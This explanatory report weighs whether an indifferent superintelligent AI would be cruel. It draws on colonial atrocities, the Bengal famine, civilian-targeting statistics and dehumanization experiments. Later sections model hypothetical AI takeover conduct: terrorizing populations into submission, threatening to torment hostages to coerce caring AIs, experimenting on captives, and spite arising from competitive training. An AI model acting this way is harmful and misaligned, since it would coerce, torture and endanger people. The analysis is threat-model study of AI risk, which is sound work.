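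Isabel Hull's *Absolute Destruction* (2005) explains the Herero genocide mainly by the habits of the German army. According to *Hull*, Proveana's catalogue entry on the book, the army's routines led officers to seek the complete destruction of the enemy as the only guarantee of security, and civilian institutions were too weak to stop them. When Trotha failed to win the decisive battle he had planned, he followed doctrine and escalated, and he continued after the Herero had ceased to be a threat. On this account, an army can commit genocide by following its routines, without having set out to do so and without any special hatred of its victims.

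Others put race at the centre. *Heart of Dunkelheit* (Washington Monthly, 2011) reviews books by Jeremy Sarkin and by David Olusoga and Casper Erichsen, who connect the genocide to supremacist racial theories, Social Darwinism and the quest for living space, and see it as a forerunner of the Holocaust. Bolaños notes in *Wo is heute das Volk der Herero* that Hull also sees continuity between Imperial and Nazi Germany, but traces it through military culture.

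Trotha's own statements support the racial account. The historian Jan-Bart Gewald quotes him describing his policy of using terror and even cruelty against Africans. *Civilized Barbarism* (MacDonald 2023) takes a similar remark from Hull's own book, where German commanders said that one cannot wage war "humanely" against "nonhumans". But Gewald also stresses the teaching of the elder Helmuth von Moltke, the most admired German general of the century, that God had ordained war and that without it the world would sink into materialism. An officer who believed this had a reason to fight any enemy to the finish, African or not.

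The German invasion of Belgium and France in 1914 offers a test of Hull's theory, because the same army faced white civilians. German troops killed about 6,500 of them in the first months, many in reprisal for civilian sniper attacks that mostly never happened. So the army was ready to massacre people it did not regard as a lower race. But it did not try to wipe out the Belgians, as it had the Herero, which suggests that racial contempt greatly increased the scale of the killing. Germany may also have held back because newspapers around the world were covering Belgium and because it hoped to use Belgian factories.

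Kleen (2016), in *Absolute Destruction a Problematic and Contradictory Book*, accuses Hull of starting with a thesis and forcing the evidence to fit it. That may be too harsh, since Hull's account, unlike a purely economic one, can explain why Trotha destroyed something his own side valued. The colony's governor, Theodor Leutwein, opposed exterminating the Herero because the colonists wanted their labour. Either a doctrine of total victory had become an end in itself, or Trotha wanted the Herero dead enough to give up that labour, or probably both. The second would make him hostile in the sense of the last section.

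### The Bengal famine

Nobody set out to kill the people who starved in Bengal in 1943. 1440 Review's *The Bengal Famine* (2022) puts the deaths at 2.1 to 3.8 million in a population of 60 million, or roughly 4 to 6 per cent. The range is wide because the data are poor and historians disagree about which deaths from diseases such as malaria to count.

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that the main problem was rising prices rather than a lack of food. Wartime spending drove up the price of rice until labourers, fishermen and others could no longer exchange what they earned or made for enough to eat. Mukerjee, in *Churchill's Secret War*, accepts that inflation mattered and names Britain's use of Indian resources for the war as a primary cause, but she also looks at the ships that could have brought grain from abroad. According to a review on the Oxford Politics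 Blog, this seemed to turn attention back to supply. The two explanations are compatible, since a large delivery of wheat would have both fed people and lowered prices.

From December 1942 the viceroy, Lord Linlithgow, and other British officials asked for ships to carry food to Bengal, and Winston Churchill's War Cabinet repeatedly refused. History News Network's *Was Churchill Responsible for the Bengal Famine?* says that Churchill declined on 4 August 1943 to send wheat. At later meetings he complained that Indians were "breeding like rabbits", according to the diary of Leopold Amery, his Secretary of State for India.

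The remark shows contempt, but not that contempt determined where the ships went. Plaut (2020), in *Churchill and the Bengal Famine*, calls the racial explanation naive as political history, because there is little evidence that Churchill's personal views about Indians influenced War Cabinet policy. Until the monsoon of 1943, the governments in Bengal, Delhi and London all blamed traders for hoarding rice. Officials who believed this would have thought the province had enough food and needed to get it to market. At least until the reports of mass starvation reached them, they would have resembled the official in the last section who signs an order because he believes it harms nobody.

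Churchill's defenders also point to crop losses and the war. History Reclaimed, a website that contests critical histories of the British Empire, notes that disease, cyclones and floods may have destroyed as much as a third of the winter rice crop. Japanese forces sank some 230 Allied ships in the Bay of Bengal between January 1942 and May 1943. In February 1944, when the Allies were gathering ships for the invasion of France, Churchill told Linlithgow's successor, Lord Wavell, that he would help all he could but that Wavell must not ask the impossible.

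In *Madhusree Mukerjee on Churchill*, an interview published by Arun (2014), Mukerjee answers that she relies on what Churchill did rather than what he said. The War Cabinet scheduled eighteen ships to load Australian wheat in September and October 1943, and sent none of them to India. She says that some of the wheat went to stockpiles. If so, military necessity is a poor excuse, because the ships were already carrying grain that could have fed Bengal instead of enlarging a reserve elsewhere. In The New York Review of Books, a sceptical reviewer of her book concedes that fewer people would probably have died if Churchill had approved a July 1943 request for 80,000 tons of wheat a month, but doubts that his failure to do so amounts to a "secret war".

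The famine in Greece is the best comparison with Bengal, because the same War Cabinet dealt with it and the victims were European. In 1942 Britain relaxed its blockade so that neutral ships could take wheat to the Greeks, even though Germany occupied the country. Wavell later complained that London took a very different attitude to starvation when it happened in Europe. The comparison isn't exact, because Swedish ships carried the Greek grain and Britain gave up very little of its own shipping. But it fits the idea that contempt led London to give Bengali lives less weight, and that it would have found ships for starving Europeans that it refused to Bengal.

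Newsinger's *The Famished Raj*, a review of Janam Mukherjee's history of the Bengal famine, blames contempt and "colonial indifference", but also Indian industrialists who grew rich from the war. The industrialists supported stripping the countryside of rice to feed their factory workers, and they had no racial contempt for the peasants who went without. Churchill knew of the famine by the summer of 1943, and Stranger's Guide's *Stories from the Bengal Famine* describes the open question as whether he then did all he could. The evidence suggests that he did not, but it leaves his reasons in doubt.

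### Statistics on attacks against civilians

Historians can pick individual cases that suit an argument. In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (2006), the political scientist Alexander Downes instead analysed wars between states from 1816 to 2003. He found two main predictors of attacks on civilians. One is desperation, when a war drags on and a government tries to limit its own losses and force the enemy to give up. The other is the desire to annex territory whose inhabitants might later rebel. His example of desperation is the British blockade of Germany in the First World War. Historians' estimates of the deaths it caused range from about 400,000 to over 750,000.

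The data behind this work cover about 100 wars. Duck of Minerva's *Tallying Collateral Damage* (2009) explains that they include low, medium and high estimates of civilian deaths, and a separate yes-or-no entry for whether each government targeted civilians. According to Huquq's *Book Reviews*, Downes also concluded that governments tend to start justifying violence by the victims' identity after they have turned to it, which is close to what Williams said about slavery. On this view, governments attack civilians to win, and later claim that the victims deserved it because of who they were.

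Later researchers found a larger role for identity. Fazal and Greene (2014), in *A Particular Difference*, repeated the analysis by Downes and two others but added a variable for whether a European state was fighting a non-European one. Attacks on civilians were significantly more likely in those wars. Earlier studies had looked for a general effect of identity and missed it, perhaps because European states had written the laws of war with one another in mind.

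MacDonald studied colonial wars, which most of this research leaves out. In 193 cases from 1816 to 2003, 76 per cent of the colonial powers targeted civilians, compared with 31 per cent of states in interstate wars. Within colonial wars, he estimated that guerrilla tactics by the other side raised the probability of targeting civilians by 18 percentage points, and a difference of race raised it by 46. The presence of a settler colony raised it by 61, relative to a colony that officials ruled directly without many settlers.

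The estimate for race is less secure than the others. It is not statistically significant in the simplest version of the model, and it depends on whether the model also includes war aims and settlers. Since 89 per cent of the colonial wars crossed a racial line, the estimate rests on a comparison with only about 21 that did not. Settlers also wanted land, the territorial motive that Downes identified, and they were often openly racist. In Queensland, farmers poisoned Aboriginal people's crops to clear pasture. A statistical model cannot easily separate greed from contempt in such cases. The race variable records only which region of the world a group came from, so it does not directly measure what anyone felt.

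MacDonald also compares pairs of wars, which are more informative than the numbers. The East India Company fought the Sikhs in the 1840s and the Santal people of Bengal in 1855, and its officials regarded both as racially inferior. The Sikhs fought set battles, and British officers praised their courage, exchanged prisoners with them and did not systematically burn their villages. The Santals raided and hid, and the governor-general approved the destruction of their villages on the ground that they had "ceased to deserve mercy". The racial difference was roughly the same in both wars, but the way the enemy fought changed both the violence and the contempt.

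Britain's wars in southern Africa allow a comparison between white and African victims. During the Boer War of 1899–1902, the British put Boer women and children in concentration camps, where thousands died of disease and malnutrition. Officials tried to improve the camps after critics at home objected, and the army charged three officers with murdering Boer prisoners and civilians. In the Zulu rebellion of 1906, colonial forces drove starving women and children back into the bush and killed every African man they met in two of the main "battles". Nobody objected when the colonial forces used expanding bullets, which the Cabinet had prohibited against the Boers. The Boers died in large numbers even though the British saw them as white, but people in London thought their deaths needed explaining.

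### What contempt added

The deadliest cases of harm without much contempt had ordinary purposes. Britain blockaded Germany to win a war, and shareholders in slaving voyages wanted a return. Downes found that desperate governments starve or bomb civilians, a finding that does not depend on the governments despising their victims. A power gap and something to gain were enough to harm hundreds of thousands of people, and probably millions in the slave trade.

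Contempt made it easier to extend such harm to nearly everyone in a group. Germany let most of its Soviet prisoners die but kept most of its Western ones alive, and the German army that killed thousands of Belgians also killed most of the Herero. Each pair differed in other ways, including the risk of retaliation, so the whole difference should not be attributed to contempt. But the Boer and Zulu wars differed in the same direction, and this pattern would be surprising if contempt had no effect.

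Contempt also made harm last longer. White Americans kept black people in a degraded position for generations after abolition, and Trotha pursued people who could no longer fight. Self-interest partly explains this persistence, since cheap labour remained valuable after emancipation, but it does not explain why white Americans built separate drinking fountains.

Contempt also added humiliation, as with the skulls on American desks and the rituals of deference that slaveholders demanded. Humiliation accounts for few of the deaths in these cases but much of the suffering, which death tolls do not measure.

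All of these judgements rest on motives that historians have had to infer, often from the papers of the people responsible. Much of what we know about what Churchill said of Indians comes from Amery, who disagreed with him. Colonial officers called massacres battles and reported that prisoners had been "shot while trying to escape", and few people wrote down what the victims said. Such gaps in the record can change a study's results. Downes had found that only 29 per cent of colonial powers targeted civilians, in a smaller sample of 84 wars. MacDonald found 76 per cent, partly because newer research had uncovered serious abuses in wars that historians had once held up as models of restraint, such as the Arab revolt of 1936.

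## What psychology shows about cruelty and hatred

Psychologists have often explained cruelty by dehumanization, which means treating or describing people as if they lacked human qualities such as feeling, reason or moral standing. On this theory, most people are inhibited from hurting other human beings but lose that inhibition when they see the victim as vermin or an object. If that were the whole explanation, even an indifferent AI might be cruel. It too would treat people as objects, so we might expect it to torment them as guards torment prisoners they regard as animals.

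The philosopher Kate Manne thinks that perpetrators of cruelty see their victims as human, contrary to this theory. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham draw on her article *Humanism: A Critique* (2016) and on similar work by others in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* (2017). On this view, someone who fails to see a victim's humanity should be indifferent to the victim's suffering and have no reason to want more of it. Yet perpetrators humiliate their victims, make them watch one another suffer, put them through show trials and tell them that they deserve it, which would make little sense if they saw them as vermin.

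Manne's example is Elliot Rodger, who carried out a mass shooting in Isla Vista, California, in 2014. He claimed to be punishing sorority women for ignoring him and preferring other men. He knew that these women could think, feel and choose, and their choices enraged him.

The psychologist Paul Bloom made a similar argument in a 2017 New Yorker essay, *The Root of All Cruelty?*. In *Dehumanization and mass violence*, Landry, Orr and Mere (2022) count him among the critics who hold that perpetrators often hurt people precisely because they believe their victims have malicious intentions. They also cite Manne's point that a person who enjoys degrading someone must at some level know that the victim can feel it.

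Under this argument, a person must recognize that a victim has a mind in order to humiliate them, but that recognition alone does not lead to humiliation. A torturer and a doctor both know that the person in front of them feels pain. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a powerful AI to understand people very well, so it would have the knowledge that cruelty requires. If it were indifferent, it would have no motive to use that knowledge to make people suffer as an end in itself.

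### Harm for gain and harm as punishment

The anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai argued in *Virtuous Violence* (2014) that most violence feels right to the people who commit it. Police who beat suspects, gangs that defend their turf and brothers who kill a sister to restore the family's honour tend to think they are doing their duty. In an earlier paper, Fiske and Rai named four moral motives: unity, hierarchy, equality and proportionality. A man who beats an insolent subordinate may believe he is upholding a rank they both ought to respect, and one who avenges a murder may believe he is making things even.

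It is hard to check whether this is true of *most* violence, because people who have hurt others have good reason to say afterwards that the victims deserved it, as Downes found governments doing, and may come to believe it. But the experiments below depend only on the narrower claim that people sometimes hurt others because they think the victims deserve it, which is hardly in doubt.

Rai and his co-authors call this moral violence. In instrumental violence, the perpetrator does not necessarily want to hurt the victim but knowingly does so to get something else. *Our Enemies Are Human. That's Why We Want To Kill Them*, a popular account of the research in Behavioral Scientist, gives the example of shooting someone to steal their money. The researchers predicted that dehumanization would increase only instrumental violence. A robber can hurt a victim more easily if he thinks the victim feels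 little, but someone who wants to punish needs a victim who can deserve blame, feel the punishment and understand the reason for it.

To test this, Rai and colleagues defined dehumanization narrowly, as a failure to recognize another person's mind. They asked how capable people thought the victims were of agency (such as planning and reasoning), experience (such as pain and hunger), and emotions such as love and hatred. They left out insults, which many earlier studies had counted as dehumanization. Someone who calls a man a worm may know that he is a man and want to degrade him for that reason.

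### Five experiments

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 187 Americans online. One group rated how much they approved of buying goods made in sweatshops and of experimenting on animals, and the other rated how much they approved of executing murderers and killing enemy soldiers. Everyone then rated how much mind the victims had. The less mind people saw in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals, the more they approved of using them. The correlation was −0.39, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. For murderers and enemy soldiers, the correlation was −0.01.

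Sweatshops and executions differ in many ways besides motive, so the second experiment (101 people) used only military drone strikes. One group considered strikes that killed Iraqi civilians as collateral damage, and the other considered strikes that killed Islamic State terrorists. A separate group of 96 people had already judged the first kind of strike to be mainly instrumental and the second mainly moral. People who saw less mind in the civilians approved of the strikes more (a correlation of −0.34). For the terrorists, the correlation was 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size.

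The other three experiments varied what people read. In the third, 363 people imagined that they could break a stranger's thumb anonymously. Some would get $2 million for it, while others learned that the man recruited poor young women into prostitution. The text described him either just as "a man" or as John, an ambitious, imaginative but insecure 29-year-old with brown hair.

The fourth experiment (352 people) tested the reverse, whether imagining harm changes how people see the victim. Participants imagined pricking a stranger's finger with a pin, either for $10 or to punish him for being evil and enjoying other people's suffering. Comparison groups read about the same strangers without imagining harm. The fifth experiment (362 people) repeated the fourth with a stranger who was asleep.

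| Experiment | What people rated | Harm for money | Harm as punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: broken thumb | Willingness to harm, 1 to 7 | John 3.90, "a man" 4.64 | John 4.13, "a man" 4.04 |
| 4: pinprick | Victim's mind, 1 to 5 | No harm 4.46, harm 3.91 | No harm 3.78, harm 3.98 |
| 5: pinprick, victim asleep | Victim's mind, 1 to 5 | No harm 2.85, harm 2.99 | No harm 2.98, harm 3.60 |

People were more willing to hurt an anonymous man than a man named John for money, but not as a punishment. Those who imagined pricking a stranger for $10 saw less mind in him, perhaps because this made the act easier to accept. Those who imagined punishing a sleeping man saw more mind in him than the comparison group did. Rai and colleagues think they did this because punishment is meaningful only if the person being punished has a mind.

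The third experiment is weaker than it looks in the table. It found an effect for money and none for punishment, but the direct test of whether the two effects differ had a P value of 0.086, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The equivalent tests in the other four experiments fell below it. "A man" is also a vaguer description than "John", and people may simply be more reluctant to hurt someone they know a little about.

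In the first two experiments, the average ratings of the victims' minds were also all above 4.4 out of 5. Hardly anyone can have thought the victims mindless, so the correlations compare people who saw full human minds with people who saw slightly less, which is still far from how a camp guard views his prisoners. Participants only reported what they would do in an imaginary situation, and people who say they would break a thumb for $2 million might not do it.

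FORRT's replication atlas lists one 2024 repeat of *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* and records it as successful. The project that ran the repeat tested a single finding from each paper, so the success supports only one of the paper's comparisons.

Fincher and colleagues objected that the definition of dehumanization was too narrow. In *Reply to Fincher et al*, Valdesolo, Graham and Rai (2018) defended its precision and pointed out that the critics did not dispute the findings. As Rai and colleagues had conceded in the original paper, the narrow definition is limited because real perpetrators may deny some human qualities and not others, or act from greed and righteousness at once.

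### The language of Nazi propaganda

Landry and colleagues looked for the denial of mind in an actual genocide. They used an online archive of Nazi propaganda in English translation and extracted the passages that referred to Jews. The passages totaled 57,011 words from 140 pieces published between November 1927 and April 1945. They grouped the text by month and kept the 58 months that had at least 100 words.

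They then counted mental-state words using a dictionary of 326 terms, divided into agency terms, such as "plan" and "think", and experience terms, such as "hurt" and "enjoy". They dated the start of the Holocaust to July 1941, when German forces moved from more limited shootings to the indiscriminate murder of Jewish civilians. If denying people's minds helps prepare the way for killing them, mental-state words should have become rarer before that date.

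In the passages about Jews, experience words became steadily rarer, while agency words stayed roughly level. Both kinds became more common over those years in passages from the same documents that were not about Jews, so the propagandists had not simply stopped writing about feelings. Words for negative emotions showed no trend in the passages about Jews, so those passages had not simply become more hostile in tone either.

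After July 1941 the propagandists used more agency words about Jews. "Plans" and "evil" became more frequent, and "love" and "benevolent" less so. Experience words as a whole did not change significantly, though "hatred" and "sadistic" became more common. Landry and colleagues call this demonization, meaning that the propaganda now portrayed Jews as capable schemers with a subhuman moral character. They suggest it may have offered a justification to killers sickened by shooting civilians. It may also have reflected fear, as the war turned against Germany and words for threats became more common.

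Agency words jumped by almost the same amount in the passages that were not about Jews (0.45 against 0.47 in the study's units), so the jump in the antisemitic passages is weaker evidence than it appears. After the jump, the trend turned upwards in the antisemitic passages and downwards in the others, but the upward turn narrowly missed statistical significance.

The evidence for the earlier decline also has gaps. The archive had too little text, or none, for 81 per cent of the months before July 1941, compared with 44 per cent afterwards. One person selected all the passages, and many of the effects were small. Counting words is also a crude method, since a sentence denying that someone feels pain still contains the word "pain". Landry and colleagues call their results suggestive rather than conclusive.

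The pattern fits a suggestion by Rai and colleagues that when the Nazis compared Jews to rats, the main effect may have been to reduce the German public's sympathy rather than to fuel the hatred of Nazi officials. Bystanders have less reason to object if they think the victims feel little, whereas an official who hates the victims needs to see them as capable of plotting and guilt. However, propaganda is written for an audience, and the people who wrote it may not have believed it.

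### Harsher sentences for "subhuman" criminals

In *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice*, Bastian, Denson and Haslam (2013) found that people who dehumanized a criminal more tended to favor harsher punishment, which is not what we would expect if people want a fully human victim when they punish. In three studies, people in Australia and the United States read about crimes such as child molestation, violence and fraud. They rated how much disgust, anger and contempt they felt, and how far they agreed with statements about the offender, such as that he "lacked self-restraint, like an animal" or was "mechanical and cold, like a robot". In the second study, 120 Americans also recommended a sentence and judged whether the offender was suitable for rehabilitation.

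People who felt more outrage also dehumanized the offender more, with correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.4. But dehumanization predicted harsher punishment even after Bastian and colleagues controlled for outrage and for the type or severity of the crime. This seems to contradict the claim that dehumanization plays no part in moral violence.

The two teams had measured different things, though. Rai's asked whether victims could plan and feel pain, while Bastian's asked whether the criminal was refined, warm, deep or open-minded. Someone who answers no to all of Bastian's questions may just have a low opinion of the criminal. In *Seven Challenges for the Dehumanization Hypothesis* (2021), the psychologist Harriet Over questioned whether apparent evidence of dehumanization is really evidence of dislike. She also pointed out that people who hate a group often attribute distinctly human vices to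 it. The Nazis, for instance, portrayed Jews as cunning.

Brennan, Enock and Over (2024) tested the objection in *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions*. People think of spite, bitterness and arrogance, like refinement, as human traits that animals lack. Someone who denies that a criminal is arrogant should therefore punish him more if seeing him as less human leads to harsher punishment, but less if dislike explains the punishment.

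They ran six studies and registered their plans for each before collecting data. The first two, with 100 people each, reproduced the earlier result. Participants wanted harsher punishment for violent criminals they saw as less refined, rational, moral and civilized. These ratings accounted for about 27 per cent of the variation in their answers about violent criminals and about 15 per cent for thieves. The next two studies added undesirable human traits to the list. The last two varied the descriptions of criminals and asked participants to make parole decisions. Overall, whether the traits were desirable explained people's choices better than whether they were distinctively human.

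Over was testing her own criticism, but Brennan and colleagues registered their plans in advance, which gave them less room to pick favourable results. They limit their conclusion to dehumanization measured by character traits, in decisions about punishment. That conclusion doesn't challenge the finding about instrumental violence, which is based on whether people think the victim can think and feel.

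The 2013 result now looks more like an effect of contempt for the offender than of failing to recognize that he has a mind. People want harsher punishment for a criminal they consider crude, cold and shallow. An indifferent agent could agree with that description without wanting him to suffer for it.

### Feeling in farm animals

Few people are angry with cows or compete with them for status, so farming is a fairly pure case of instrumental harm. In *Increased perception of the experience dimension of the animal mind*, Potocka and Bielecki (2023) tested whether attributing more feeling to farm animals leads people to treat them better. They recruited 664 Polish adults and analysed the answers of 471, excluding those who failed checks or took too long. One group read about the pain, fear and hunger of cows and pigs, another read about the animals' anger, joy, pleasure and personalities, and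 a control group read about colours. Everyone then wrote a short social media post on what they had read.

Participants next divided an imaginary farm's income of 23,000 zlotys between the upkeep of ten animals and their own profit. They were told that the animals needed at least 11,500 zlotys, but they could spend less. The most generous option gave the animals 18,000 and still left the farmer 5,000. The researchers treated lower spending on the animals as a sign of greater willingness to harm them. They also asked how acceptable participants found practices such as raising cattle for meat.

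People who saw more capacity for feeling in the animals were less willing to harm them, and the effect was clearest in the budgets. Attributing humanlike thought to the animals did not explain this effect. The capacity for pain, fear, hunger and thirst mattered most, and once people recognized these, also recognizing joy or personality made no further difference. Potocka and Bielecki conclude that people play down animals' feelings to justify harm before they do it, as well as to excuse it afterwards.

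The budget was imaginary, and a reader who has just written a post about suffering pigs may feel some pressure to look consistent. If the result is right, the text works only on people who already give some weight to an animal's suffering. An indifferent agent could believe all of it and still leave the budget unchanged.

### An agent without anger or rivalry

Dehumanization seems to help people commit instrumental violence by weakening a restraint. An agent that gives human welfare zero weight has no such restraint, so it doesn't need to dehumanize anybody. It would break a man's thumb for a small gain whether he was described as "a man" or as John, and however well it understood his pain. In this respect it would be more dangerous than most of the people in these experiments, who were at least somewhat more reluctant to hurt a man they could picture.

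But the same agent would lack the motives behind moral violence, because it would feel no moral anger and no rivalry over status. Punishing someone beyond any practical need requires wanting him to suffer because he deserves it, and humiliating him usually requires caring where he stands in relation to oneself or others. This supports the premise that gratuitous cruelty, meaning suffering inflicted beyond what serves any further goal of the agent, depends on an attitude towards the victim that an indifferent agent would not have. This does not rule out cruelty that serves a purpose, such as frightening other people into obedience, or settle whether AI models trained on human writing pick up something that works like anger.

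None of the studies measured gratuitous cruelty directly, because every harm participants could inflict came with either a reward or a reason to punish. The division into instrumental and moral violence has no obvious place for the sadist who hurts an innocent person because he enjoys it. He wants his victim to suffer, so he is not indifferent and does not refute the premise. But his case shows that an agent without moral anger or rivalry could still be cruel if it took pleasure, or anything that worked like pleasure, in pain.

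The subjects were also all human. A participant who says he would hurt a stranger for money probably has some sympathy that the money outweighs, and he can feel anger and pride in other situations. No experiment on such people can test a mind that lacks all three. The conclusion about an indifferent AI therefore depends on the argument about what cruelty requires. The experiments support that conclusion only by showing that, in people, the motive to use someone and the motive to punish him can occur separately.

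## How an agent without hatred could still be cruel

In the land example, the indifferent agent cleared the land without tormenting the inhabitants (Option A), because also tormenting them (Option C) would have cut progress on its goal from 100 to 98. If news of the torment would also frighten the neighbours into leaving the building site alone, raising progress under C to 103, the agent would pick C. It would do so without hating anybody, because a lack of hatred rules out only suffering that serves no purpose.

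Mild concern for the victims wouldn't prevent this either. C now scores 103 − 300w, while building around the people (Option B) still scores 99 whatever the weight, so the agent torments them unless w is above about 0.013. An agent with a weight of 0.012, which would have built around the people in the original example, now scores C at 99.4 and torments them.

The indifferent agent also has no reason to look for a gentler method. If two ways of frightening the neighbours work equally well, the agent doesn't care which one hurts more.

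### Terror in colonial wars

European officers wrote down rules for frightening people into submission, the best known of them in Callwell's *Small Wars* (1896), a British manual on fighting irregular opponents. An army normally wins by defeating the enemy's army or taking the enemy's capital. Where the enemy had neither, Callwell wrote, regular troops had to resort to "cattle lifting and village burning". People can avoid a battle more easily than they can protect their food, and once they have lost some of it, they may submit for fear of losing more.

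Callwell thought destruction was useful only up to a point, and told officers to aim at "the overawing and not the exasperation of the enemy". He admired General Hoche, who pacified the Vendée in western France in the 1790s after his predecessors had failed to do so by devastating it. Hoche's troops seized the peasants' cattle and grain, took the leading inhabitants hostage, and returned them all when the peasants gave up their weapons. In Burma, British troops destroyed villages that harboured bandits but took care to spare those that were the bandits' victims.

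This kind of terror works only if obedience makes people safer. Villagers who expect the troops to burn their homes even if they obey have no reason to submit, and may fight harder. Suppose tormenting the inhabitants gives the agent 103 if the neighbours submit and 93 if they fight back. If the neighbours submit with probability p, the expected result is 93 + 10p, which beats the 100 from Option A only when p is above 0.7.

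In *Press the thumb onto the eye*, a study of British, German and Dutch colonial warfare, Menger (2022) writes that colonial officers often overestimated the chance that killing people would make others surrender. In 1896 Robert Baden-Powell, who later founded the Scouts, had the chief Uwini shot without a proper trial in what is now Zimbabwe. Uwini's followers began to surrender the next day. Baden-Powell credited the execution, but the followers had also been without water for more than 48 hours. The execution of another chief, Makoni, probably backfired. Months later a Shona leader told an officer that he did not dare surrender because the whites had shot Makoni when he did.

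Menger argues that racial contempt encouraged these mistakes. Officers believed that Africans and Asians understood only violence, so they used it even where the military situation did not call for it. Callwell claimed that "uncivilized races attribute leniency to timidity". Colonial terror is therefore not a pure case of cruelty without contempt. An AI without such beliefs about its victims might judge better when terror would work. It would then use less terror than the colonial armies did, but nothing would stop it from using terror when it would work.

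Colonial governments relied on terror partly because they were weak. In 1889 the German force in South West Africa, a colony one and a half times the size of Germany, had twenty-one white soldiers, according to 1914-1918-online's *Colonial Policy, Colonial Conflicts and War before 1914*. Fear was the cheapest way for a tiny minority with little money to control a large population. An AI would be in a similar position for as long as it needed people to run power stations or could not protect its computers from them. Once machines did the work and people could no longer interfere, the AI would have no use for their obedience and so no reason to frighten them, but it would also have lost a reason to keep them alive.

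### Threats against those who care

An agent that is indifferent to people could threaten them to extract concessions from another agent that cares about them. Imagine that one powerful AI is indifferent to humans and another gives their welfare a weight of 0.02. The indifferent AI demands resources and says it will torment people if the other refuses. If the torment would reduce those people's welfare by 200 units, the caring AI will give up as much as 4 units of its own goal to prevent it. The same threat could work against a human government.

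Suppose the indifferent AI demands 3 units and threatens to torment people if it is refused, and carrying out the threat would use up 2 units. If the target gives in with probability p, the AI gains 3p − 2(1 − p) on average, which is positive when p is above 0.4. At p = 0.6 the average gain is 1 unit, and the AI torments people in four cases out of ten. If the target always gave in, nobody would be hurt, but the AI would have a strong reason to make another demand.

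Threats would be pointless against a target known never to give in. But that policy is hard for a caring agent to keep. Once it faces a credible threat, it can save people from 200 units of harm by giving up 3 units of its goal, while holding out means letting them suffer to deter later threats.

Refusal is also a problem for the indifferent AI, since it would then have to spend 2 units on torment that can no longer change the target's answer. It might still do so if other potential targets were watching, or if it had committed itself beforehand, for instance by leaving the punishment to a program it cannot stop.

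An AI that uses humans only as hostages against its rivals would still have a reason to threaten people after it stopped needing their obedience or labour. Greater ability might even make its threats more believable. The threats would become useless if no other powerful agent cared about human welfare, or if the AI had no rivals left, so they are most dangerous where some AIs care about people and others do not. An AI that cares about people might protect them in many ways, but its concern would also give its rivals a reason to hold them hostage.

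### Experiments on people

People have also hurt others to learn something. From 1932 to 1972, the United States Public Health Service followed about 400 black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, to see how the untreated disease progressed. It withheld penicillin even after it became the standard treatment. Racial contempt surely made it easier to choose these men and keep deceiving them, but the study didn't depend on anyone wanting them to suffer.

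An experiment is useful to an agent if it improves a later decision. Suppose an AI wants to sedate a hostile population and has two drugs, one that would give it 100 units of progress and one that would give it 90. If it has to guess which is better, with even odds, it expects 95. A trial on captives that identified the better drug would therefore be worth up to 5 units to the AI. An indifferent AI would run the trial if doing so set it back by less than that, however painful the trial was. Once it knew which drug was better, it would gain nothing by repeating the trial.

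This suggests that experiments on people would decline as the AI learned more, although new technology would raise new questions. A very capable AI might also get its answers from medical records, harmless tests or computer models. But a computer model of a person detailed enough to predict how he responds to pain might itself feel pain, a possibility the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls mind crime.

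Most of what an AI would want to know about people would matter to it only while they could affect its plans. It might stay interested in them longer as examples of evolved minds, particularly if it expected to meet more of them elsewhere in the universe. This is speculative, and the AI might need only a few people to study, or none if it had already recorded enough.

### Farming and suffering as a by-product

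Terror depends on causing pain, but in farming pain is a side effect, and a producer would do just as well if his animals felt nothing. Egg producers put hens in cages because a building then holds more birds and needs fewer workers. According to the Food and Agriculture Organization, more than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat each year, most of them chickens.

The economists Matthews and Sumner (2015) measured the cost of better housing for hens on an American farm that used three systems at the same site. Eggs from an aviary, where hens can move around the building, cost about 36 per cent more to produce than eggs from conventional cages. Eggs from larger cages with perches and nesting areas cost about 13 per cent more. One farm can't represent the whole industry, but it helps the comparison that the same management ran all three systems.

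A modern hen lays a dozen eggs in about two weeks. If those eggs cost a dollar to produce in conventional cages, keeping the hen out of such a cage for those two weeks would cost the farmer another 36 cents. He may think that worth paying and still not pay it, because a competitor who keeps the cages can undercut him. Competition can therefore make a producer who cares a little about hens act as though he were indifferent. The European Union avoided this problem by banning conventional cages from 2012, which imposed the cost on all its producers at once.

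Farmers protect their animals from suffering that reduces output, but an animal can be both productive and miserable. Many meat chickens bred to reach slaughter weight in about six weeks have trouble walking. A lame bird can still be profitable if it keeps eating and gaining weight.

An AI would have a reason to farm people only if their bodies or brains produced something it could not make more efficiently in another way. A very capable AI seems unlikely to have such a reason for long. The longer-lasting danger is to minds that the AI creates. If it ran its factories with software that could feel, it would design that software for output and would remove the pain only if this improved the work or took no extra resources. Nobody knows whether software can feel. If it can, an indifferent AI might cause such suffering for as long as it had work to do, long after it had stopped using humans.

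### Spite without emotion

An AI that feels no hatred could still place negative weight on others' welfare. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, a 2023 report by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton from the Center on Long-Term Risk, defines a spiteful agent as one that is intrinsically motivated to frustrate others' preferences, at least under some conditions. Such an agent may want to harm everyone, only those who have wronged it, or only members of a particular group. The report describes several ways training could favour this motive.

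Competition during training is one way an agent could become cruel without hatred. Suppose developers train several agents in a game and copy the one with the highest score. An agent with 10 points is losing to a rival with 12. If it gives up 1 point to make the rival lose 4, it wins 9 to 8. After many such games, training may produce an agent that wants to harm its rivals, rather than one that only calculates when harming them would help. Developers could remove this pressure by rewarding each agent for its own score instead of its rank, because keeping 10 points would then be better than dropping to 9.

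Bargaining can also favour spite. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver is known to prefer a crash to losing, the other does better to swerve. A spiteful agent has the same advantage when it makes a threat. An indifferent agent has little reason to carry out a threat after the target refuses, but a spiteful one wants to, so a target that knows it is spiteful is more likely to give in.

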